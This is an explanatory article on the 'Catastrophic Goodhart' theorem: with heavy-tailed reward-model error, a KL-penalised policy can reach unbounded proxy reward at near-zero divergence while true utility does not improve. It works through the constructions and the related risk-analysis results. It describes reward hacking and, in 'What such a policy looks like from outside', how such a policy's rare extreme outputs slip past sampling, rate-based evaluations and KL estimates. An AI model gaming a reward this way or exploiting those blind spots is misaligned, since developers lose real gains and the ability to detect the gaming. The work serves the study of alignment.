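# Why a KL penalty can leave proxy reward unlimited and true utility unchanged when reward error has a Pareto tail

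## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Catastrophic Goodhart is one way that training an AI system on an imperfect reward can fail. Developers who train a language model to earn a high score usually also penalise it for drifting from the model it started as, and they usually measure that drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They hope that a model that stays close to its starting point cannot go far wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that it can when the errors in the score follow a power law, so that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. A model can then have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, yet be no better than the starting model at what the developers wanted. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a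 good measure once people make it a target.

### Training on a proxy

The claim concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with a language model that can already write text. People judge samples of the model's output, and a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements as a number. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output, so a language model is a policy. The base policy, π0, is the language model before reinforcement learning.

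The proxy reward U is the score the reward model gives an output. The true utility V is how well the output serves what the developer actually wants, which nobody observes directly. The error X is defined as U − V, so U = V + X holds without any assumption. The assumptions concern the distribution of X. When outputs are sampled from the base policy, U, V and X are random variables, and "the error has a Pareto tail" describes how often the base policy produces outputs that the reward model overrates by a very large amount.

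The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the same quantity with the sign reversed, V − U, the "proxy gap". It uses "reward hacking" only for optimisation that moves probability towards outputs with high proxy reward while V gets worse. Catastrophic Goodhart is milder by definition, because it only requires that V fail to rise. It is called catastrophic because the entire hoped-for gain is lost.

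A reward model is most reliable on text similar to its training data, and Kwa and colleagues think the KL penalty is mainly meant to keep the policy close to such text. They cite experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in which true utility began to decline once the policy had moved too far in KL divergence. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert lists what such over-optimised models produce: repeated text, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters, and reasoning that is easy to follow but badly wrong. Lambert also reports that most RLHF implementations used a KL penalty as of 2026.

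The KL penalty is no longer universal outside RLHF. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course that many recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped it. In much of this training, a program checks the answer, and such rewards are harder to over-optimise than a learned reward model. The theorem therefore applies most directly to training that still uses a learned reward and in which the penalty is meant to limit the effect of the reward's errors.

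### KL divergence, as a penalty and as a budget

For a policy π and the base policy π0, the definition is

KL(π||π0) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π0(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. It is the average, over outputs of the new policy, of the log of how much more likely the new policy makes each output than the base policy does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

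In a simple example, a model has only two possible outputs, an ordinary answer and an odd one. The base policy gives the odd answer 1% of the time, and the new policy gives it 10% of the time. The odd answer contributes 0.10 × log(0.10/0.01) = 0.230 nats and the ordinary answer 0.90 × log(0.90/0.99) = −0.086 nats, for a KL divergence of about 0.144 nats. Swapping the policies would give about 0.071, so the order matters. A policy that never gives the odd answer is only 0.010 nats from the base policy. But if the base policy never gave the odd answer, any new policy that sometimes gave it would be infinitely far away. The penalty therefore comes from outputs that the new policy makes more likely, and dropping a rare output adds very little to it.

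KL divergence weights each log ratio by the new probability, so a very large relative change to a very rare event can add little to the divergence. Suppose the odd answer has a base probability of one in a million and the new policy raises this to one in a thousand. The answer is now a thousand times more likely, but the KL divergence is 0.006 nats, far less than in the first example.

There are two common ways to use the quantity. In the penalised version the algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

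E[U] − β KL(π||π0),

where E[U] is the expected proxy reward under π and the penalty coefficient β sets the price of each nat. In the budgeted version it maximises E[U] subject to KL(π||π0) being at most some ε. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, write the budget as a limit that must hold for every prompt separately. Practice has moved between the two. According to Lambert, the first work to apply RLHF to language models chose a target KL and let a controller raise or lower β by up to 2% at a time to meet it, while current practice, where it keeps the penalty at all, favours a small fixed β.

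When the penalised problem has a solution, that solution multiplies each output's base probability by exp(U/β), then divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. This is called exponential tilting. The total is the expectation of exp(U/β) under the base policy. Tilting works only if this expectation is finite, which depends on the tail of U.

### Heavy tails, light tails and the tail index

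The tail of a random variable X is the probability that X exceeds t, for large t. In their textbook *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, Nair, Wierman and Zwart use the exponential distribution to separate heavy tails from light ones. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive μ, its tail divided by exp(−μt) grows without limit along some sequence of ever larger t. They prove that this is equivalent to E[exp(λX)] being infinite for every positive λ. If the expectation is finite for at least one positive λ, the distribution is light-tailed. They warn that usage varies between fields. Under their definition, the exponential and Gaussian distributions are both light-tailed, although the exponential has a much fatter tail. Kwa and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition, which requires the ratio to tend to infinity as t grows, not just along some sequence. Power laws satisfy both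 definitions.

With λ = 1/β, the expectation in this definition is the normalizing constant for exponential tilting. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, this constant is infinite however large β is, so the tilted policy does not exist.

The Pareto distribution is the simplest power law:

P(X exceeds t) = t^(−a) for t at least 1.

The exponent a is the tail index, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. Every Pareto distribution is heavy-tailed, since exp(μt) eventually outgrows any power of t.

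| Distribution | P(exceeds 10) | P(exceeds 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 8 × 10^(−24) | about 10^(−2174) |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 5 × 10^(−5) | 4 × 10^(−44) |
| Pareto, index 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Pareto, index 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

A Gaussian tail is far thinner than a Pareto tail even when the Gaussian is made wider. With a standard deviation of 10, a Gaussian error exceeds 100 with a probability of only 8 × 10^(−24). When the threshold rises from 100 to 1,000, the probability of exceeding it falls by a factor of 100 for the Pareto tail of index 2 and by a factor of about 10^391 for the exponential tail. Given enough samples, a base policy with Pareto errors will produce outputs that the reward model overrates by a thousand, but one with exponential errors of similar typical size will in effect never do so.

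The tail index a also determines which averages are finite. The mean of a Pareto variable X is 1 plus the integral of t^(−a) from 1 to infinity, which equals a/(a − 1) if a exceeds 1 and is infinite otherwise. In general, the average of X^k is finite only if k is less than a, so the variance is finite only if a exceeds 2. For example, a Pareto error of index 3 has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, while one of index 2 has mean 2 and infinite variance.

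Real data seldom follow t^(−a) exactly, but most results about power laws need only a looser condition called regular variation. *Rate-Based Causal Discovery for Heavy-Tailed Models* (2026) defines a tail as regularly varying with index a if, for every positive c, the probability of exceeding ct divided by the probability of exceeding t approaches c^(−a) as t grows. Doubling a high threshold then multiplies the probability of exceeding it by roughly 2^(−a). An equivalent definition is that the tail equals t^(−a) times a slowly varying factor, such as a logarithm, whose value at ct divided by its value at t approaches 1. Student's t distribution, for example, has a regularly varying tail with index equal to its degrees of freedom.

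The rules for when the mean and variance are finite carry over, except exactly at the boundary, where finiteness depends on the slowly varying factor. For example, at index 1, a pure Pareto tail has an infinite mean, but a tail of the form 1/(t (log t)^2) has a finite one. Regular variation is also narrower than heavy-tailedness. *Extreme proxies for causal identification* (2026) names the lognormal distribution, and Weibull distributions with shape parameter below one, as not regularly varying, though both are heavy-tailed.

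### The theorem

The result has two parts, which Kwa and colleagues prove separately and then combine.

- Suppose that the proxy reward U is heavy-tailed under the base policy and has a finite mean. Then for every number M and every positive ε there is a policy π with E[U] above M and KL(π||π0) below ε.
- Suppose that the true utility V is light-tailed under the base policy. Then as KL(π||π0) tends to zero, the expectation of V under π tends to its value under the base policy.

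A light upper tail only prevents V from ending up above the base value; preventing it from ending up below also requires a light lower tail. If V is light-tailed in both directions and X is heavy-tailed, then U is heavy-tailed too, whether or not V and X are independent. Both parts then apply to the same policies, so one can choose a sequence of policies along which the proxy reward goes to infinity, the KL divergence goes to zero, and the true utility approaches its base value.

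The penalised objective therefore has no maximum, however large β is. Even with a severe penalty of β = 10, the theorem guarantees a policy with an expected proxy reward above 1,000 and a KL divergence below 0.001, so the penalty subtracts less than 0.01 from its score. The same argument works for any reward target M. A KL budget does not limit reward either, because every positive budget, however small, admits policies with arbitrarily high expected reward. Zhang and colleagues restate the theorem in this form. The second part, applied to U in place of V, shows that if U were light-tailed, a small KL divergence would allow only a small gain in proxy reward.

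The argument began in 2023, when Kwa and Thomas published posts on the forum LessWrong that modelled optimisation as selecting only the outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. They examined what happens to V as the threshold rises, assuming that error and utility were independent, which readers found hard to believe of real reward models. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (Kwa, post of 15 May 2024) replaced the threshold with the KL penalty used in actual RLHF and dropped the independence assumption. The paper with Garriga-Alonso followed at the NeurIPS conference that December. It keeps the threshold model as a second line of argument, which still requires independence.

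The theorem proves that certain policies exist. It does not show whether a training algorithm that starts from π0 and improves by small steps would reach one of them, or how many other policies score as well. Kwa and colleagues call the low-KL policies one family of high-performing policies, not a unique optimum. They think it more likely that training under a KL penalty would send the reward and the divergence to infinity together, in which case V might rise.

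## How can a policy stay close to the base model and still have unlimited proxy reward?

A policy can do this by copying the base policy almost all the time and very occasionally giving an output with an enormous proxy reward. These rewards dominate the average, but the outputs are so rare that they add almost nothing to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove the first part of their theorem by constructing such a policy. Their construction depends only on the distribution of U under the base policy, not on V.

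Every policy in the construction has a finite average reward. Only the sequence of policies as a whole has no ceiling.

### Moving probability above a threshold

Take a threshold t far above the rewards that the base policy usually earns, and let q be the base probability that U exceeds t. Then pick a larger probability p for the same event. The new policy is

π(y) = (p/q) π0(y) for every output y with U above t,

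π(y) = ((1 − p)/(1 − q)) π0(y) for every other output.

The first line raises the total probability of the high-reward outputs from q to p. The second lowers the total probability of the rest from 1 − q to 1 − p, so the probabilities still sum to one. The probabilities of all outputs on the same side of the threshold are multiplied by the same factor, so they stay in the same proportion to each other as under the base policy.

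For example, suppose that all of the reward U is error (V is ignored), that U has a pure Pareto tail of index 2, and that the threshold t is 10,000. The base policy exceeds t once in 100 million outputs. Let the new policy exceed it once in 1,000. Each output above the threshold then becomes 100,000 times as likely, and every other output becomes 0.1% less likely.

The KL divergence is easy to compute because the log ratio takes only two values. It equals log(p/q) on the high-reward outputs, which have total probability p under the new policy, and log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) on the rest, which have total probability 1 − p. Averaging gives

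KL(π||π0) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This equals the divergence for a model with only two possible outputs. In the example, the first term is 0.001 × log(100,000) = 0.0115 and the second is −0.0010, so the total is 0.0105 nats. The second term is negative whenever p exceeds q, so the first term, p log(p/q), is then an upper bound on the divergence.

No other policy with the same p has a smaller KL divergence from π0. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence of any policy from π0 is the two-group formula above plus an average of the divergences within the two groups. That average is never negative, and it is zero when the policy keeps π0's proportions within each group. Kwa and colleagues first prove the theorem for distributions of reward, then use the chain rule to extend it to policies. Their policy multiplies the probability of each output under π0 by a factor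 that depends only on the output's reward, so the KL divergence between the two policies equals the KL divergence between their reward distributions.

The gain in expected proxy reward follows from writing both averages in the same way. Under the base policy,

E[U] = q E[U | U > t] + (1 − q) E[U | U ≤ t],

where both conditional averages are those of the base policy. The new policy leaves the conditional averages alone and replaces q by p. Subtracting one expression from the other gives

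gain = (p − q) (E[U | U > t] − E[U | U ≤ t]).

The construction moves a probability of p − q from the lower group to the upper one, which raises the average reward by p − q times the difference between the two groups' averages. In the example, the average is 20,000 above the threshold and just under 2 below it, so the gain is 0.001 × 19,998, or about 20. The average reward therefore rises from 2 under the base policy to about 22 under the new one, with a KL divergence of roughly a hundredth of a nat.

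### The average reward above the threshold

The proof by Kwa and colleagues uses only the obvious fact that outputs with reward above t have an average reward above t. For a power law one can say how far above. The average can be split into the threshold and the average overshoot:

E[U | U > t] = t + (1/q) × (the integral of P(U > x) from x = t to infinity).

Karamata's theorem gives the size of the integral. In the version that Li (2025), in *Toward a Hazard Rate Framework for Regular and Rapid Variation*, states, a function f that varies regularly with exponent ρ below −1 satisfies

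t f(t) / (integral of f from t to infinity) → −ρ − 1.

The tail P(U > t) is such a function, with ρ = −a, as long as the tail index a exceeds 1. The integral is therefore close to t q/(a − 1) for large t, and

E[U | U > t] ≈ t + t/(a − 1) = a t/(a − 1).

For a pure Pareto tail, this is exact at every threshold of 1 or more. The average reward of outputs above the threshold is twice the threshold when the index is 2, and 1.5 times the threshold when it is 3.

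The lecture notes *Regularly varying functions* contain a short proof for integrals up to t that adapts directly to integrals beyond t. Substituting x = ut turns the integral divided by t q into an integral over u from 1 to infinity of P(U > ut)/P(U > t). By the definition of regular variation, this ratio approaches u^(−a) for each u, and the integral of u^(−a) from 1 to infinity is 1/(a − 1). The Potter bounds justify taking the limit inside the integral. For any fixed positive δ, they show that the ratio is at most 2u^(−a+δ) once t is large enough, and this bound has a finite integral if δ is less than a − 1.

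Insurers and hydrologists call the average overshoot the mean excess. Under a power law it grows in proportion to the threshold, whereas for an exponential distribution it is constant, so the average overshoot is the same for losses above a million as for losses above a thousand. *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (Ghosh and Resnick, 2009) explains how statisticians recognise a power law by plotting the mean excess against the threshold and looking for a straight line. The paper proves that for independent data with a regularly varying tail and a above 1, the suitably rescaled plot converges to a line of slope 1/(a − 1). When a is below 1, the plot converges to a random curve, which carries no reliable information about a slope.

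In finance, the average beyond a high quantile is called the expected shortfall, a standard measure of risk. *Exact Moderate and Large Deviations for Linear Processes* (2011) derives the same factor, a/(a − 1), for the expected shortfall of sums of dependent heavy-tailed variables.

### Why the reward outgrows the divergence

When p is small and q is much smaller still, the two formulas simplify to

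gain ≈ p × a t/(a − 1),

KL ≈ p × (log(p/q) − 1).

The reward term and the KL term both contain the factor p, so we can compare them by how their other factors grow with the threshold t. The reward factor is proportional to t. The log ratio in the KL term is at most log(1/q). Li lists as a basic property of regularly varying functions that the logarithm of the function, divided by log t, tends to the function's exponent, so log(1/q) grows like a log t, where a is the tail index. If the threshold rises from 10,000 to 100,000, the event's average reward grows tenfold, but for index 2, log(1/q) rises only from 18.4 to 23.0.

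If the error is exponential with mean 1, the average reward above t is t + 1 and log(1/q) is exactly t, so reward and log ratio grow at the same rate. At the earlier values t = 10,000 and p = 1/1,000, the gain is 10 and the KL divergence is also about 10 nats. A higher threshold does not help, because each unit of reward still requires about one nat. Under the Pareto error of index 2, the same t and p gave a gain of 20 with a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats.

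Comparing reward with log ratio also shows when a rare, high-scoring output adds too little reward for the KL divergence it requires. Kwa and colleagues used an automated search method called Accelerated Coordinate Gradient to find token sequences that an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, scores highly. The best sequence had a reward of 2.24 and a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model Llama 2-chat. They then considered a policy that outputs this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copies Llama 2-chat. Its KL divergence is 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,340), or about 13.4 nats, but its average reward rises by only 0.026. Selecting good outputs from Llama 2-chat's own samples would gain far more reward for the same divergence. The policy gains so little because the sequence is extremely unlikely under the base model, while its reward is only a little above average. When reward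 error has a Pareto tail, some outputs have rewards large enough to make up for their rarity.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with the same structure but a different tail. A selector looks at n random draws from a Weibull distribution, P(X > x) = exp(−x^θ) with θ below 1, which is heavy-tailed but not a power law. It picks the largest draw with a small probability ε, and otherwise picks one at random. The largest draw is on average of order (log n)^(1/θ), and the KL divergence of the selector's choice from a random choice, averaged over the draws, is roughly ε log n. If ε = c/log n, the divergence stays bounded as n grows, but the expected value of the selected draw grows at least as fast as (log n)^(1/θ − 1), which is log n for θ = 1/2. If instead ε = (log n)^(−1.5), still with θ = 1/2, the divergence goes to zero while the expected value grows like the square root of log n.

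### How fast should the new probability shrink?

The last step is to choose p for each threshold t. If p stays fixed as t rises, the gain goes to infinity, but so does the divergence, because the log ratio keeps growing. If p shrinks too fast, the extreme outputs become too rare to affect the average.

Kwa and colleagues choose p = c/t for a constant c, with t > c so that p is less than 1. They shift the rewards so that the base policy's average is zero. The average below the threshold is then negative and the average above it exceeds t, so the gain is more than (c/t − q) t = c − tq. Because the mean is finite, tq goes to zero as t grows, so the gain is at least c in the limit.

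The divergence is at most (c/t) log(1/q), and the proof uses heavy-tailedness only to show that this bound tends to zero as t grows. Under the definition Kwa and colleagues use, for every positive λ, q exceeds exp(−λt) once t is large enough. Then log(1/q) is below λt, so the divergence is below cλ, and λ can be arbitrarily small. To reach a reward target M, one chooses c above M and then raises t until the divergence falls below the required ε.

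For a fixed c, the gain stays bounded. By Karamata's theorem it tends to c a/(a − 1), which is more than the c that the proof guarantees. With index 2 and c = 1, the gain is almost exactly 2 at both t = 10^4 and t = 10^8, while the divergence falls from 8.2 × 10^(−4) to 1.7 × 10^(−7) nats. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the construction with a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Its tail index is 3, so the limit for c = 1 is 1.5, not 1 as their caption states. This mistake does not affect the theorem.

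A slower choice makes a single sequence of policies reach every target. Let p = t^(−s) for some s between 0 and 1. Then, for a pure Pareto tail and large t,

gain ≈ (a/(a − 1)) t^(1 − s),

KL ≈ t^(−s) ((a − s) log t − 1).

The gain goes to infinity because 1 − s is positive. The divergence goes to zero because any negative power of t shrinks faster than log t grows. The illustration with the Student t distribution uses s = 0.8, and at t = 10,000 it gives a gain of about 9.5 for 0.012 nats. For a pure Pareto error of index 2, again with V ignored, the same s gives these values:

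| Threshold t | Base probability q | New probability p | Ratio p/q | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^2 | 10^(−4) | 2.5 × 10^(−2) | 250 | 5.0 | 0.11 |
| 10^4 | 10^(−8) | 6.3 × 10^(−4) | 63,000 | 12.6 | 6.3 × 10^(−3) |
| 10^6 | 10^(−12) | 1.6 × 10^(−5) | 16 million | 31.7 | 2.5 × 10^(−4) |
| 10^8 | 10^(−16) | 4.0 × 10^(−7) | 4 billion | 79.6 | 8.4 × 10^(−6) |

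Each hundredfold rise in the threshold multiplies the gain by about 2.5. Over the last two steps, the divergence falls by factors of about 26 and 29. But the extreme outputs become increasingly frequent compared with the base policy, reaching four billion times as often in the last row.

The probability p does not have to be a power of t. Under a power law with a above 1, the gain goes to infinity and the divergence to zero whenever p t goes to infinity and p log t goes to zero, so p can range from slightly more than 1/t to slightly less than 1/log t. The range is narrower for heavy tails that are lighter than any power law. For a Weibull error with θ = 0.9, log(1/q) equals t^0.9, so p = t^(−0.8) would make the divergence grow, but p = t^(−0.95) would still work. The choice p = c/t works for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean.

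The same formulas give a policy with an expected proxy reward of 1,002 and a KL divergence of 0.00055 nats. The Pareto error still has index 2, the threshold is 20 million, and the policy exceeds it once in 40,000 outputs. Those outputs have an average reward of 40 million, so they add 1,000 to the overall average. Even a penalty coefficient of β = 10 subtracts only 0.0055.

### What such a policy looks like from outside

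Someone who reads the outputs of such a policy will usually see nothing unusual. In the table row with t = 10^6, about one output in 63,000 lies above the threshold, and the entire gain of 31.7 comes from these outputs. A sample of 1,000 outputs contains none of them about 98% of the time. The outputs in such a sample are distributed like the base policy's outputs below the threshold, and their average proxy reward is typically close to the base policy's.

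Evaluations that count how often something happens will not detect the change either. Under this construction, the probability of any set of outputs changes by at most p − q, which is 0.0016 percentage points in the same row. That limit applies to the shares of correct answers and refusals, and to the share of outputs with any other yes-or-no property.

Estimating the KL divergence from samples is similarly uninformative. Every ordinary output has a log ratio of about −0.000016, so a sample without an extreme output gives an estimate indistinguishable from zero. An extreme output has a log ratio of 16.6, but only one output in 63,000 is extreme.

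The extreme outputs are easy to recognise once they occur, because each has a reward above a million, while half of the base policy's outputs in this example have a reward below 1.5. A developer who checks the largest individual rewards, and not just the average, would notice the first extreme output as soon as it appeared. On average, it appears after 63,000 outputs at t = 10^6 and after about 2.5 million at t = 10^8.

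## For exactly which error tails does this happen, and who showed it first?

The proxy reward U is unlimited at every positive KL budget exactly when U is heavy-tailed under the base policy, meaning that E[exp(λU)] is infinite for every positive λ. If the expectation is finite for even one positive λ, every budget limits the reward. Breuer and Csiszár (2013) proved this for financial losses in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, eleven years before Kwa and colleagues published their theorem about language models.

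Below, E_0 is the average under the base policy π0, and E_π is the average under a policy π. The base average of U is finite, since otherwise the base policy would already have unlimited reward.

### If some λ works, every budget limits the reward

Suppose that E_0[exp(λU)] is finite for one positive λ. Then every policy π satisfies the Donsker–Varadhan inequality:

E_π[U] ≤ ( KL(π||π0) + log E_0[exp(λU)] ) / λ.

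The proof compares π with the exponentially tilted policy π_λ, which multiplies π0(y) by exp(λU(y)) and divides by E_0[exp(λU)]. The log ratio of π to π_λ equals the log ratio of π to π0, minus λU, plus log E_0[exp(λU)]. Averaging under π gives

KL(π||π_λ) = KL(π||π0) − λ E_π[U] + log E_0[exp(λU)].

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right side is at least zero, and rearranging gives the inequality. The two sides are equal when π = π_λ.

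The bound also implies that a small budget allows only a small gain. As λ goes to zero, log E_0[exp(λU)]/λ approaches the base average of U. We can therefore choose λ to bring this term as close as we like to the base average, then choose a budget ε small enough to make ε/λ negligible. The same argument works for true utility V, which proves the second part of the theorem.

Each λ gives a different bound, and risk analysts call the lowest one the entropic value-at-risk. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017) give its value for a Gaussian loss in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*. With a KL budget of ε, that value is the mean plus √(2ε) standard deviations. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) states that, for bounded losses, the lowest bound equals the largest average loss within the budget. In the earlier example with Pareto errors of index 2, a divergence of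 0.0105 nats gave a gain of 20. The same divergence can raise the average of a Gaussian reward with standard deviation 1 by at most 0.145, and that of an exponential reward with mean 1 by at most 0.152.

Even when a KL budget limits the average reward, there may be no policy that reaches the limit. Consider a reward with density proportional to exp(−u)/u^3 for u at least 1. This density can be tilted, meaning multiplied by exp(λu) and renormalized, only for λ up to 1. Tilting with λ = 1 cancels the exponential factor and leaves a Pareto distribution of index 2, with an average reward of 2 and a KL divergence of 0.48 nats from the base policy. For any smaller budget, a weaker tilt is optimal. For a larger budget ε, a result of Breuer and Csiszár implies that the average reward can come arbitrarily close to ε + 1.52 but never reach it. A policy can approach this limit by following the tilted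 policy almost always and producing far more extreme outputs with a tiny probability.

### If no λ works, no budget limits the reward

When no positive λ works, the tilted policy does not exist, but a tilted policy for a clipped reward does. Let U_B be the smaller of U and a cap B, which serves only as a device in the proof. Pick any β, and let π_B be the policy that multiplies π0 by exp(U_B/β) and renormalises. The identity above, with λ = 1/β and U_B in place of U, gives

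E_{π_B}[U_B] − β KL(π_B||π0) = β log E_0[exp(U_B/β)].

As B rises, the right side grows towards β log E_0[exp(U/β)], which is infinite. The unclipped reward U is never below U_B, so π_B's expected reward is at least as high under U as under U_B. The penalised objective is therefore unbounded for every β.

The budgeted problem requires one more step, because π_B may be far from the base policy π0. Consider a policy that draws a share δ of its outputs from π_B and the rest from π0. Its gain in average reward is δ times that of π_B, and its KL divergence is at most δ times that of π_B because KL divergence is convex.

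For a high enough B, the gain G and divergence K of π_B satisfy G − βK ≥ βε. If K is at most ε, then π_B is within the budget and gains at least βε. If K is larger, the mixture with δ = ε/K has a divergence of at most ε and a gain of εG/K, which exceeds βε because G exceeds βK.

In this argument, β can be chosen freely and is unrelated to the coefficient that a developer uses in training. For example, to gain 1,000 within a budget of 0.001 nats, one sets β to a million.

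Mixing also shows that if reward is unlimited under one KL budget, it is unlimited under every positive budget. For example, if policies within 1 nat of the base policy had unlimited reward, mixing them into the base policy with a weight of 0.001 would give unlimited reward within 0.001 nats.

To prove the result without mixing, Breuer and Csiszár discard all outputs with a reward above a high level n or below a low level −m, then tilt what remains. Discarding these outputs adds almost no divergence if both levels are extreme. They then raise n while weakening the tilt, so that the average reward goes to infinity and the divergence goes to zero. For example, to reach an average reward of M, start with λ = 1/M². Once n is high enough, this tilt gives an average reward above M, so some weaker tilt gives exactly M. The weaker tilt's divergence from the truncated base policy is at most 1/M +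 m/M², which goes to zero as M grows.

The exact condition covers some rewards that the stricter definition used by Kwa and colleagues leaves out. Suppose the possible rewards are 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, each the square of the one before, with base probabilities proportional to exp(−√u). Then E_0[exp(λU)] is infinite for every positive λ, because λu outgrows √u, so a KL penalty leaves the reward unlimited. But the tail just above a possible reward u is only about exp(−u), because the next possible reward is u². It therefore does not meet the stricter definition, which requires the tail to exceed every exponential at all large thresholds.

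### Which distributions meet the condition

Every Pareto tail does. Whenever U exceeds t, exp(λU) exceeds exp(λt), so for every threshold t

E_0[exp(λU)] ≥ exp(λt) t^(−a).

The right side goes to infinity as t grows, for every positive λ and every tail index a. With λ = 0.01 and a = 2, it is about 0.02 at t = 1,000 and about 3 × 10^35 at t = 10,000.

| Distribution of U under the base policy | Positive λ with finite E[exp(λU)] | β for which the penalised objective is bounded | Largest gain within 0.01 nats |
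|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | all | all | 0.141 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | below 1 | above 1 | 0.148 |
| Lognormal | none | none | unlimited |
| Pareto, any index above 1 | none | none | unlimited |

In the exponential row, a KL penalty with β at or below 1 is too weak to give the penalised objective a maximum, but any KL budget still limits the reward.

The condition concerns the reward U, whereas the usual worry is about the error X = U − V. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects the two:

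(E_0[exp(λX)])² ≤ E_0[exp(2λU)] × E_0[exp(−2λV)].

If U is light-tailed and V has a light lower tail, both factors on the right are finite for small λ, so X is light-tailed too. A heavy-tailed error therefore makes the reward heavy-tailed whenever V has a light lower tail. Without that assumption, large errors can coincide with very low true utility and cancel it out in the reward. Kwa and colleagues note that U can then be light-tailed while X and V are heavy-tailed, but they consider this unusual.

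### A single policy with infinite expected reward

A single policy can also have an infinite expected reward while staying very close to the base policy.

Let the base reward be pure Pareto with index a above 1, so that its density is a u^(−a−1). Let π_1 be the policy that multiplies the probability of each output by U^(a−1)/a. Its reward has density u^(−2), which is the Pareto distribution of index 1, and this distribution has an infinite mean. The log ratio of π_1 to π0 is (a − 1) log u − log a. Under π_1 the average of log u is 1, so

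KL(π_1||π0) = a − 1 − log a.

The KL divergence of π_1 from the base policy is a − 1 − log a, which is 0.307 nats for a = 2. It is finite even though the expected reward is infinite, because the log ratio between the two policies grows only with the logarithm of the reward. Mixing a share δ of π_1 into the base policy keeps the expected reward infinite and reduces the divergence to at most δ(a − 1 − log a). For a = 2 and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.003 nats, and the exact divergence is about 0.00012 nats.

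As with the threshold construction, a sample of outputs would show little of this. Of a million outputs, about 10,000 come from π_1, and together they typically contribute only about 0.1 to an average reward of about 2.

Such policies exist for every heavy-tailed reward. Within any divergence budget ε, there is a policy with average reward above 4, another above 16, another above 64, and so on. Mixing these policies with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives a policy whose divergence is also at most ε. They contribute at least 2, 4, 8 and so on to its average reward, which is therefore infinite.

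### The earlier discovery in risk analysis

A bank or insurer estimates its expected loss with a reference model fitted to past data. In robust risk analysis, an analyst who doubts the model computes the largest expected loss over all models within some KL radius of it. This is the budgeted problem, with loss in place of proxy reward and the reference model in place of the base policy. Breuer and Csiszár also treat a version that subtracts a penalty proportional to the divergence from the reference model, which corresponds to the penalised problem.

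Their proof, dated January 2013, appears to be the first. They had already given an explicit formula for the worst case in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints* (2013), under conditions that exclude heavy tails. They also cite a 2011 paper by Ahmadi-Javid that solves the problem with a one-variable formula but, they say, leaves out what they call the pathological cases, which include heavy tails.

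Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) focused on heavy tails in *What's in a ball?*. They showed that every KL ball, however small, around a model with a tail heavier than exponential contains models with an infinite mean. They credit earlier hints to Glasserman and Xu (2014), Watson and Holmes (2014), and Schneider and Schweizer (2015), and draw on Breuer and Csiszár for results about other divergences.

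Kruse and colleagues first show that, under a mild regularity condition, an alternative model has finite KL divergence from the reference model if the negative log of the reference density has a finite average under the alternative. For a Pareto reference model, this means that the log of the loss must have a finite average, but the loss itself can have an infinite average.

They then reduce the divergence by splicing. The spliced model matches the reference model up to a level M. Above M, it keeps the same total probability but distributes it according to the heavier-tailed alternative. With a Pareto reference model of index 2, an alternative of index 1 and M = 10, the splice changes only how the top 1% of losses, those above 10, are distributed. This change makes the mean infinite, yet the KL divergence is only 0.01 × 0.307, or about 0.003 nats. The threshold construction, by contrast,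 makes losses above its threshold more frequent.

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis*, found that every KL ball around a power-law model contains distributions with even heavier tails, which decay only like 1/(log x)². With such a tail, squaring the threshold, for example from a million to a trillion, reduces the probability of exceeding it only by a factor of four.

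Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, proves that for divergences that grow like KL, the ball contains an infinite-mean model for any regularly varying tail with index above 1, not just the exact Pareto. The worst-case average loss beyond any high quantile is therefore infinite. Deo constructs the heavier tails by power tilting, which multiplies probabilities by a power of the loss, as π_1 does with the reward.

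These researchers treat the unlimited value as a defect of the method. Kruse and colleagues call the analysis overly pessimistic unless one accepts that the true expected loss may be infinite, and their journal version, *The Joint Impact of F-Divergences and Reference Models* (2019), describes the worst cases as infinitely pessimistic. Blanchet and Murthy call such worst-case analyses "neither useful nor interesting". This is reasonable for an insurer, because nothing pushes real losses towards the worst model in the ball, so an infinite answer means only that the ball is too large. In reinforcement learning, however, the worst model corresponds to a policy with high reward, and the algorithm searches for such policies.

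The risk papers cover only one quantity, the loss. Kwa and colleagues added a second, true utility, and asked what happens to it under the policies that earn the unlimited reward.

### The other direction of KL

The condition on tails applies to KL(π||π0), the direction that RLHF uses. The reverse divergence, KL(π0||π), averages the log ratio of π0 to π over outputs of the base policy. An output that the base policy almost never gives has almost no weight in this average, so making it common increases the divergence only by making other outputs less likely.

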